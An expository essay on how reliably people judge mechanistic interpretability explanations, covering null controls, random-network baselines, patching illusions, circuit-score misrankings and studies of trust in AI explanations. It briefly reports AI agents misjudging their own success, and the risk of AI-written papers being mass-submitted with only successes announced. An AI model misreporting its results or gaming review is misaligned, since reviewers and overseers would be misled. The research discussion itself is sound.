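Coherence is much stronger evidence when it consists of agreement between independent measurements. Trout himself mentions the physicist Jean Perrin, who in 1913 argued for the existence of molecules by pointing out that very different methods of measuring the same quantity gave matching values. A false theory might fit one of these measurements by luck, but it would be very unlikely to fit all of them.

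Continuing with the invented numbers above, suppose an account makes three separate predictions, and each comes out right for 90% of correct accounts and 30% of incorrect ones. All three come out right for 73% of correct accounts (0.9³) and 3% of incorrect ones (0.3³). If all three do, a reviewer who started out 50% sure that the account was correct should now be about 96% sure. This is stronger evidence than the five drafts gave, because a false story now has to succeed every time instead of just once.

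Both the patching results and the copying test give some support to the claim that GPT-2 Small's name movers copy names. The two tests are not fully independent, because the same team ran both on the same model. But they could have disagreed, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a fluent description of copying.

### Two things that detail can do

Adding a detail to an account can never make the whole account more likely to be true, and it usually makes it less likely, because the detail could be wrong. Suppose each description of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 26 were right would be 0.98²⁶, or about 59%. If people prefer explanations with more causes, as Zemla and colleagues found, then adding heads might make the account more satisfying but less likely to be entirely correct.

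Detail is still valuable when it gives people something to check. Researchers could refute "Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names to the output" in an afternoon if it is false, whereas "The model keeps track of names" is hard to refute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer initially gives the specific claim a 20% chance of being true, and that a test would support it 95% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If the test succeeds, the reviewer should be about 83% sure of the claim. The vaguer claim that *some* heads copy names remains at least as probable, since the specific claim implies it, but only the specific claim identifies which heads to test.

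Numbers can make an account even easier to refute than names do. Jolly and Chang repeat the psychologist Paul Meehl's argument, made more than 50 years ago, that better measurement makes a theory easier to refute if it predicts that two groups will differ by a particular amount. If the theory predicts only that the groups will differ, better measurement makes it easier to confirm, because a precise enough experiment will detect even a trivial difference. An account that predicts only that disabling a head will change a model's output is similarly easy to confirm, because researchers can measure the output exactly and many heads, when disabled, change it slightly. An account that predicted how far the preference for "Mary" would fall would be easier to refute.

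However, a team has to risk being wrong before it sees the result. If it disables a head, sees the preference fall by a certain amount and then adds that amount to its explanation, the number describes the experiment but does not test the explanation. Readers can easily miss this in hindsight, because a number that fits the explanation looks like one that the explanation predicted. Only a new measurement, for example on other sentences, could count against the explanation.

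Other details add no way to show that an account is wrong. They may be irrelevant, like the frontal lobe in the neuroscience experiments, or they may be about the right mechanism but too vague to test. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative name movers are a hedge against mistakes. This makes the circuit seem more complete, since it gives a purpose to heads that otherwise appear to work against the right answer. But it gives a reviewer no further reason to believe the account until somebody works out how those heads would behave if they were not hedging.

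## Convincing accounts of mechanisms that are not there

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations.

A scan divides the brain into thousands of small blocks, and the mistake was to test each one without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan had 50,000 blocks and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing active by luck, about 50 would appear active. Someone who didn't know the fish was dead could have used real measurements to write a coherent account of where salmon process human emotions.

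In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that AI researchers have the same problem. In one experiment, they replaced the parameters of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers and recorded its activity on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in that activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

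A random network has learned nothing about films, but it still turns different words into different numbers. A probe can learn which numbers tend to accompany words like "dreadful", and so learn something about sentiment that BERT has not.

### What would an untrained network have scored?

A null control is the same analysis run on a system that lacks the claimed mechanism. If a probe detects sentiment in a trained network but does just as well on one with random weights, its success is not evidence that training produced a representation of sentiment. Similarly, if false accounts are coherent as often as true ones, coherence gives a reviewer little reason to believe an account.

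Méloux and colleagues turn this into a test. They run the analysis on the trained network and on many randomised copies, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

They applied the test to probes for sentiment in BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. A third experiment tested probes for the locations of named places in Pythia-160M, a small model. Its final layers beat copies that kept the trained numbers for each word but had random parameters everywhere else.

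A failed null control doesn't prove an account false. BERT may well represent sentiment, and its later layers outperformed the random copies by a wider margin. With only 20 copies, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

Passing is also weak evidence, and Méloux and colleagues themselves call the correction "a very low bar". A randomised GPT-2 Small would have no consistent preference for "Mary", so almost any account of how the trained model arrives at that name would pass, including the false one in which the name movers copy both names.

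### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. To test the description, a language model takes it along with a set of passages with words marked, and predicts which marks show where the feature was active. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

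In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues used this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. At the largest size, the scores for trained and random models overlapped.

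Three features from a fully randomised network show what the scores can hide.

| Description (shortened) | What the feature responded to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The word "vegetables", often associated with food, health and nutrition | The word "vegetables" | 0.960 |
| Polite expressions of gratitude in informal writing | The fragment "cou", as in "couple" | 0.946 |
| An organisation, group or place where people gather | The fragment "thel", as in "Ethel" | 0.937 |

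The description of the vegetable feature is accurate. The other two are wrong but score almost as well. The scoring model may have relied on the same fragment turning up repeatedly among the marked words, rather than on the description. A reviewer who saw only "polite expressions of gratitude, 0.946" would think that the network had a sophisticated social concept.

Trained and random networks do not always score alike. Random networks scored relatively poorly at the smallest size, 70 million parameters. Earlier researchers had found that such scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Another team found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones when the data were chess games.

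Heap and colleagues also found that features in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few words or fragments. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features also had accurate descriptions. The average scores did not show this difference. A reviewer could look for features of this kind, but a well-chosen example from a random network might still pass for one from a trained network.

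### Structure that was already in the text

One reply is that the autoencoders are describing something real. Text has a lot of structure before any network processes it, because each passage uses only a few of all possible words and concepts. Heap and colleagues show how a random network can preserve this. Suppose a list **z** records which few of many possible items are present, and a table of numbers **D** turns it into the network's input, **x** = **Dz**. A random layer multiplies the input by another table, **W**:

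**Wx** = **W**(**Dz**) = (**WD**)**z**

The same few items are still present in **z**. The layer has only changed the pattern of numbers that represents each one, and an autoencoder can learn the new patterns. Real networks also contain steps other than simple multiplication, but in small simulations random networks seemed to preserve this structure and sometimes sharpen it. Heap and colleagues do not establish how much each effect contributes.

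Their control experiment fits this explanation. They took a trained network and gave every word new random numbers each time it appeared, so that two occurrences of "vegetables" no longer had the same numbers. The scores then fell to about chance.

The reply supports the description of the vegetable feature, since part of the random network's activity does follow that word, but it doesn't show that the model has learned what vegetables are and uses this to choose its next word. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to establish that autoencoders have found learned features in a trained model. They accept that autoencoders can find such features.

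### With enough features, some will fit

The salmon's original problem, too many chances to succeed, directly affects autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction, the pattern of activity it stood for, was set at random and never changed, so the autoencoder could learn only when to use each feature.

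The researchers used autoencoders with 73,728 features each for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. In one test, they looked for the single feature that best predicted a concept, such as whether a product review was positive. At one setting, features with fixed random directions predicted the concepts with 70% accuracy, the same as ordinary features. They point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

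Their headline results are harder to interpret. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the readability of their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. But in the version that did best on most tests, the directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, enough for a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with one unrelated to its starting point, so such an autoencoder can learn a good deal. When the directions could not move at all, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6.

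Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features and the best found 43%. They found mainly the most common features, which account for most of the variation, so they could score well while missing most of the features.

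### A neuron that changed its meaning

In 2021, before sparse autoencoders became popular, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in BERT, which they called an "interpretability illusion". A single neuron seemed to represent one concept when they looked at one collection of text, and a different concept in another.

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. Any collection contains only some kinds of sentence, so the strongest examples may share a theme that reflects the collection more than the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to a complicated mixture of length, tone and subject. In a set of encyclopedia articles, the sentences with the right mixture might all be about battles, while in a set of novels they might all be arguments between lovers. A reviewer who saw only the battle sentences would call it a war neuron, since every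 example would fit that label.

Language models that describe autoencoder features work from the same kind of evidence. Researchers can remedy this illusion fairly easily by repeating the exercise on other collections. A null control might not catch it, because the neuron could be responding to something the network really learned.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even perfect measurements can fit more than one account of how a network works. Suppose a small network detects whether exactly one of two switches is on. It might check whether at least one is on and whether both are, then output yes if only the first check succeeds. Or it might check whether the left switch alone is on and whether the right switch alone is on, then output yes if either check succeeds. The two algorithms give the same answer in all four possible cases, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one the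 network uses.

Looking inside the network helps decide between two algorithms only if it contains the steps of one and not the other. A large network may have parts that correspond to both, with the output depending on all of them. A researcher who looked for either algorithm would find it, but the two accounts can't both describe the whole mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues report that this happens in practice. They cite another 2025 study led by Méloux, in which researchers searched toy networks exhaustively and found multiple incompatible explanations, even for random networks. This happened whether the researchers found a circuit first and then interpreted it, or started with an algorithm and then looked for it in the network.

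They consider this a deeper problem than the one in the salmon study. Correcting for the number of tests removed the salmon's false positives, but no amount of data can distinguish between accounts that predict the same measurements. Statisticians call such a question non-identifiable. The effect of disabling a particular head on a particular set of prompts has a single answer, but the question of whether the model does the task in that head may not, because other parts can often do the same job, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small did.

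To test whether a network uses a proposed algorithm, researchers match parts of the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. They then swap the activity for one step between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find explanations even for random networks.

An account of an algorithm can fit a random network perfectly if the translation between the network's activity and the algorithm is complicated enough. A random network usually responds differently to different inputs, so the translation could work out the input from the activity and then carry out the algorithm itself. The algorithm would then be in the translation rather than in the network. Allowing only simple translations makes a good fit harder to achieve by accident, but it assumes that networks store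 information in simple ways, and researchers have to defend that assumption separately.

Smaller decisions can produce a false account too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from two versions of a network trained to write steps of mathematical proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads from each version overlapped a lot, which suggested a shared circuit. But some heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule decided which ones to include. When Sheng and Fu chose among the tied heads at random, the overlap fell sharply. A fixed rule can pick the same heads in both versions even if nothing about those heads is special.

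They also note that in the Mary and John task, different heads can appear necessary depending on whether researchers swap the two names or change the wording of the sentence. A reviewer who read about only one of these experiments would see a definite list of heads, with no sign that the other experiment would have produced a different list.

Having several accounts is harmless when they describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. But it is a problem for a safety team that wants to remove a capability by disabling a circuit, because the model may be able to use another circuit.

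### When the experiment opens the pathway

The change made in activation patching can itself mislead, even though changing the model and observing the result seems to avoid many of these problems. In *subspace patching*, researchers replace only the part of the activity that lies along one chosen direction. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that this can affect the output through a pathway the model does not normally use, and they called the result an interpretability illusion.

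In a simplified example, the network's activity consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, although later parts would switch the answer to "Mary" if it rose to 1. A researcher patches activity from a "Mary" sentence into a "John" sentence, along the direction in which both numbers rise equally.

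| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" sentence | −1 | 0 | John |
| "Mary" sentence | 1 | 0 | Mary |
| "John" sentence after patching along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | Mary |
| "John" sentence after replacing both numbers | 1 | 0 | John |

For the original sentences, the model gets its answers from elsewhere in the network. Patching along the diagonal turns a difference in the first number, which the model doesn't use, into a change in the second, which is normally dormant. That change switches the answer, so the researcher concludes that the diagonal carries the name. But replacing both numbers has no effect, which suggests that something is wrong.

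Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also cover explanations that most people would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their patches. The two groups therefore disagree about what counts as an illusion and how often one occurs. Neither argument gives a reviewer grounds to treat a successful patch as proof that the model normally uses the pathway in question.

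### A higher score for the worse circuit

A reviewer who distrusts an explanation might rely on the score reported with it. For a circuit, this score often measures behavioural faithfulness, like the 87% that Wang and colleagues measured after replacing all the activity outside their circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score.

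They took circuits from four automatic search methods, applied to four tasks in pretrained language models, including the Mary and John task. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, scoring each circuit on one set of prompts and using a separate set to decide which was better. For most tasks, the better circuit was the one that gave the same answer as the full model more often. When they replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, the worse circuit got the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

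The score was therefore still informative, and choosing the wrong circuit in these pairs lowered agreement by only about one to two percentage points on average. The mistakes could be much larger with other replacements. For a task in which the model had to complete a year so that it came after an earlier one, Geng and colleagues made altered versions of the published circuit and set activity outside them to zero. The worse of two altered circuits then got the higher score in 53.4% of pairs, and its answers were right about 26 percentage points less often on average.

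They found a similar problem with the published GPT-2 circuit for "Mary". They compared it with altered versions, replacing activity outside each circuit with averages, as Wang and colleagues had done. The worse circuit got the better score in 33.9% of these comparisons, where it was worse by an average of 6.6 points.

Using more scores has limited benefit. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the search methods, the worse circuit did better on all three scores. Geng and colleagues also used networks built to contain a known circuit. In the most extreme of these, with activity outside the circuit set to zero, altered circuits outscored the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, even though they matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often.

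Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacements. The heads in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and the test replaces those signals. A circuit can then score well because it copes with the artificial conditions, even if it does badly under normal ones. To check this, the team took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals. For 96 pairs, they found that restoring a particular set of signals put the better circuit first, and the same set also worked on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so the result is better evidence that the replacements *can* reverse a ranking than that they usually do.

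In this study, a "worse" circuit is one that reproduces the model's answers less often. Such a circuit could still be closer to what the model does, and the measure of agreement also relied on replacing activity outside the circuit. But these limits give a reviewer no reason to trust the score more, since neither the score nor the measure of agreement shows whether the circuit's parts do what the account claims.

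None of these teams measured how often reviewers believe false accounts. Language models, not people, wrote and scored the feature descriptions, and the circuit scores were calculated. A reviewer who looked at the examples for the "polite gratitude" feature might reject that description within seconds. The researchers also set out to find failures, often in random or specially built networks, so their results can't be used to estimate how many published accounts are false.

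## How well people judge explanations of AI systems

The experiments most similar to reviewing a mechanistic explanation use much simpler explanations, such as a list of the facts about a borrower that raised their predicted risk. Most participants know little about AI. There is less evidence on specialists, and it comes mainly from studies that compare what AI systems can do against experts' judgements.

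### Lenders who felt they understood the model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth among people who mostly had no practical experience of AI. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, each with a model's prediction of how likely the borrower was to default. The model combined 100 decision trees, too many for anyone to follow. To explain each prediction, the spreadsheet showed facts about the applicant that had raised the predicted risk in red cells and those that had lowered it in blue. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 percentage points.

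These effects are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. They share out the gap between a baseline, here 32%, and the model's prediction for one applicant:

predicted risk = 32% + effect of credit history + effect of dependants + effects of the other facts

The effects always add up to the prediction, so the explanations were correct, but they were incomplete. The effect of having three dependants could change with the applicant's other circumstances, and a single row does not show how.

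Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A 4 meant knowing which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant knowing each fact's exact effect and how the facts interact.

| Stage | Average rating, 40 supervised participants | Average rating, 107 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
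| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

As in the experiments with zippers, most people ended up less sure. The supervised participants first lowered their ratings when they had to explain the model in 50 to 100 words. The online participants wrote the same kind of explanation, but their ratings hardly changed then and fell only when they saw how many questions they had got wrong.

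Chromik and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. Supervised participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing their explanations, and online participants spent 6.7. This is plausible, but one group also came from a university mailing list and the other from a website that pays people to take part in studies. If effort is the reason, a reviewer who explains an account in a hurry may not discover what they have missed.

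The online ratings also help show how much of the illusion comes merely from rating oneself more than once, which the earlier experiments left open. These participants rated themselves three times in a row with little change, so the drop of a full point at the end probably came from seeing their results.

The test had eight questions. In six of them, participants predicted the model's output for a new applicant by choosing one of five ranges, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or the safest of three applicants. Someone guessing at random would get about 1.9 right. The supervised participants averaged 2.85 and the online participants 2.66, so both groups had learned only a little.

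People lowered their ratings of their own understanding when they saw the results, which is stronger evidence that they had overrated it than these low scores are. The scores alone do not prove it, because someone who rightly gave themselves a 4 would know that credit history mattered more than dependants but could still choose the wrong range.

Participants also said how confident they were in each answer. The online group was more confident on average, although its predictions were further from the model's. Chromik and colleagues did not report whether individuals were more confident in the answers they got right, which is needed to measure discrimination.

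Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and some built rules from a few cases. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, which left out other facts that mattered, such as gender. When a case broke a rule they expected the model to follow, some participants called the AI illogical. A reader of a circuit analysis could similarly blame the model for breaking a rule that exists only in the reader's summary.

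### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists had found that people are more likely to agree to a request when it comes with a reason, even one that conveys no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether placebo explanations, which also convey no information, affect people's trust in software. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations. One group saw real explanations, one saw placebo explanations, and one saw none. Eiband and colleagues concluded that placebo explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones.

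An experiment with 30 people is weak support for that conclusion. With ten people in each group, the difference between groups must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Real explanations could therefore have been considerably more persuasive than placebos without the experiment detecting the difference.

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 162 people used an unreliable system for a task whose results are hard to check. People who saw potentially misleading explanations reported more trust in the system than people who saw only its predictions.

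*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), a University of Bremen study, suggests the opposite. Participants decided whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest with the help of an AI's prediction. Some also saw a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which the team called bogus. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI.

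The difference may arise because people have opinions about songs, so a listener who thinks a song is dreadful can doubt an explanation of why it won. Someone who cannot assess a task lacks that reason for doubt. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in many other ways. If it is right, reviewers of mechanistic accounts should worry about accepting explanations too easily, because most people have no intuition about what attention head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small should do.

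All three studies measured how far people trusted or followed a system, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether to believe an explanation. People can do one without the other. A person might follow a recommendation because the software seems competent, without thinking much about the explanation. A reviewer might also believe an explanation and trust the model less because of it, for example if it described how the model deceives its users.

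### Longer answers and surer readers

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, so a reader's confidence may depend on the writing as well as the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024), people judged how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. The researchers knew the right answers and the model's internal confidence in each of its answers, so they could compare people with the model in two ways.

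- The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's.
- The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

With the model's default explanations, people tended to overestimate how often the model was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Longer explanations also got higher ratings in the neuroscience experiments, but here the researchers could check people's confidence against the correct answers. This result concerns calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. It would imply that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones only if length raised their confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

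The researchers then adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. A narrower calibration gap does not guarantee good calibration. If a model is 90% confident and right 60% of the time, readers who match its confidence exactly will be 30 percentage points too confident. The improvement in discrimination is more informative because it means people became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

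But they probably did not become better judges of explanations. The model had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, and the new wording included this information, which was missing from the default wording. Interpretability researchers could likewise tell readers how sure they are of the role they give each attention head, as the GPT-2 team did when they said they had run out of time to examine the duplicate token heads.

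This remedy works only if the author is more confident in correct explanations than in wrong ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that leading models now succeed more often in their benchmark tests but are still poor at telling when they have succeeded. A model might be able to tell when it is unsure about a quiz question but not when its account of a circuit is wrong.

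### Data scientists and conference reviewers

Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists and machine-learning engineers using interpretability tools. According to Chromik and colleagues, these practitioners took the tools' charts at face value and did not use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. Collaris and colleagues had earlier evaluated explanations for fraud detection and found that users did not question whether the explanations were valid, even when the researchers provoked them to.

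These observations describe how practitioners behaved, but neither measures how often they accepted false explanations. The tools also summarised how a model's inputs affect its outputs, which is a more modest aim than describing a mechanism. Still, Kaur and colleagues' participants mostly did not question the charts, even though they had the training and a reason to do so.

Peer reviewers have a clearer duty to look for faults. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge some of the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

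Disagreement puts a limit on how accurate the committees can have been. Suppose there is one right decision for each paper. Whenever two committees disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the average share of wrong decisions must be at least

25% / 2 = 12.5%

The true share could be much higher, because the committees could also agree on the wrong decision. But "right" here means that a paper deserves a place at the conference, and two reviewers could agree that a paper's claims are true but disagree about whether they are important. NeurIPS also does not expect reviewers to verify every line, so acceptance is not meant to certify that a mechanism exists.

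AI systems have already produced papers that got past reviewers. The developers of The AI Scientist-v2 submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Because they disclosed all three submissions, readers know the success rate was one in three. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a less candid developer could submit many papers and announce only the successes, since AI systems write them cheaply. This resembles the problem of discarded drafts, but here the reviewers do the filtering, and only the developer knows how many papers they rejected.

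### Using experts' labels as the answer key

Researchers usually check an AI system's explanations of circuits by comparing them with explanations that human experts have published. Haklay and colleagues did this for their interpretability agent, and their scoring shows what "competitive with the experts" can mean.

The agent received 20 prompts for a task and the list of components in the published circuit. It had to describe what each component does and then group components with the same role. Another language model, GPT-5, read each description and matched it to one of the roles in the original paper. The agent scored a point if GPT-5 picked the role that the experts had given that component.

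This is a multiple-choice test, and some versions of it are easy. The experts described only two roles in a circuit that helps GPT-2 Small complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one, so a judge choosing at random would match half of the components correctly. The circuit for "Mary and John" sentences in Pythia-160M had seven roles, so a random choice would be right about one time in seven. In both cases, a vague description could be matched correctly as long as it was closer to the right role than to the others.

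The score also didn't reflect how the agent had reached its conclusions. The agent ran about 14 experiments or other queries per component, often on sentences it had made up to test a hypothesis. For comparison, the team had the same language model write all its descriptions from a fixed set of results, without running anything itself. This system scored about as well. A reviewer who saw only the two sets of explanations and their scores would have no reason to prefer the explanations that had passed further tests.

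The most serious problem was with the answer key. The agent's experiments first cast doubt on the label of the "previous token" head in Pythia-160M, which behaved as its label describes in only 42% of passages. But the team tested the head on ordinary text rather than on the sentences for which the experts had proposed the label, so the label might still be right for the original task.

A second case is harder to excuse because the researchers used examples of the task itself. LLaMA-7B, a larger model, is given sentences such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and has to output what Box F contains. In 2024, researchers classed 40 of its attention heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. They recorded how often each head attended most to the right object, and how often its output,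 translated directly into words, most favoured a wrong object from the same prompt. Four of the heads show the range of results.

| Head | Attended most to the right object | Output most favoured a wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% |

The label fits the first two heads well, but head 24.5 usually promotes the wrong object, and head 14.13 almost never attends to the right one. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object in at least half of the examples, and five favoured a wrong object in more than half.

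The label may still describe the group accurately. If the accurate heads have stronger effects than the others, the 40 together could reliably retrieve the right object. But a reader who looked up head 24.5 in the published list would form a false belief about it.

Haklay and three others on the team had also worked on the 2024 study. They found the exceptions only when they investigated why the AI systems' descriptions differed from their own. They presumably knew the account better than any reviewer could, but that had not been enough to show them where the label was wrong.

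Errors in the answer key distort scores. An agent that described head 24.5 correctly would lose a point, while one that had memorised the published labels would gain a point for repeating the mistake. An agent can also guess without having memorised anything. When the team described the task with the boxes to Claude and asked about the circuit, Claude said that it did not recognise it, then outlined a mechanism much like the published one without running any experiments. The original researchers had to test their outline, but a reader comparing the two texts might not notice this difference.

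To avoid relying on experts' labels, Haklay and colleagues tried a test based on the model alone. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their parameters should barely change the model's output. The size of the change therefore gives a distance between any two heads. The team could then score a grouping with a standard measure called the silhouette, calculated for each head as

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

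where *a* is the head's average distance from the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the heads in each group are close together and far from the rest, and a negative score means that many heads are in the wrong group.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
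| "Mary and John", GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groupings did better than random ones on every task, so the experts had found real structure even where individual labels were doubtful. The agent did worse than the experts on average, and the gap was widest on the task about objects in boxes. Its best run out of 15 beat the experts on three tasks, but with that many attempts some will do well by luck.

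This test checks only whether the right heads are grouped together, so it could help a reviewer judge the groups in a circuit diagram but not their labels. For example, relabelling the name movers as heads that detect verbs would not change the silhouette score.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Experts' published accounts can mislead, but experts may do better when they judge someone else's account. In an encouraging example, Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had written the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as if for NeurIPS. The agent could not have found the original papers' answers online.

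One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "personas" into traits and control them by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data is failing on new data, using its internal activity if that helps. Both agents had to make claims about what goes on inside a model, though neither paper was a circuit analysis.

| | Personas | Tables of data |
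|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

The reviewers objected mainly to the reasoning. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked better than simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal would. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that those particular signals did not work, but he rejected the general conclusion. A reviewer of a mechanistic account has to distinguish what a team tested from what it claims.

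Nguyen also noticed that the main text and an appendix gave incompatible descriptions of the paper's alarm, and that the alarm's accuracy measure fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data. He could make these objections because the paper included enough detail for him to find the problems.

In the personas paper, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. David Africa, the reviewer, suspected that this was circular, since a model could pick up the vocabulary without acquiring the trait. He also thought that the agent had chosen its five traits by hand, and noted that the results did not hold when the agent extended the set to ten. But he singled out as significant the finding that a model could take on the *style* of a harmful AI without giving harmful answers.

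The study does not test whether experts can resist a persuasive false account, because the agents' papers were poorly written. The first versions were so hard to follow that Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to rewrite them more accessibly. Even after that, Africa found the prose "dense and heavily hedged", and Nguyen could not quickly tell what was important. The original personas paper had 15 figures in its main text, while the agent's had no charts of its results there. The poor writing may even have made the reviewers harsher, although their objections to the methods would have been just as valid if the papers had been well written.

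The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An ordinary reviewer would not have been comparing the paper with their own, and would not usually have spent months on the same problem, as Nguyen had. The two rejections may therefore show the best that expert reviewers can do, rather than how they usually perform.

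Before the experiments, 12 of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Their estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%, with a median of 30%. People who know that an AI wrote an account may therefore have very different expectations before reading it.

The agents also had AI reviewers. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same criticisms as the humans but mixed fatal flaws with minor ones. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues decline to call the stricter reviewer accurate, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well on two bad papers.

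The scores from the human reviewers, Africa and Nguyen, also cannot show how well they tell good research from bad, because they scored two rejected papers and no good one. Their detailed reasons suggest that they are excellent at this.

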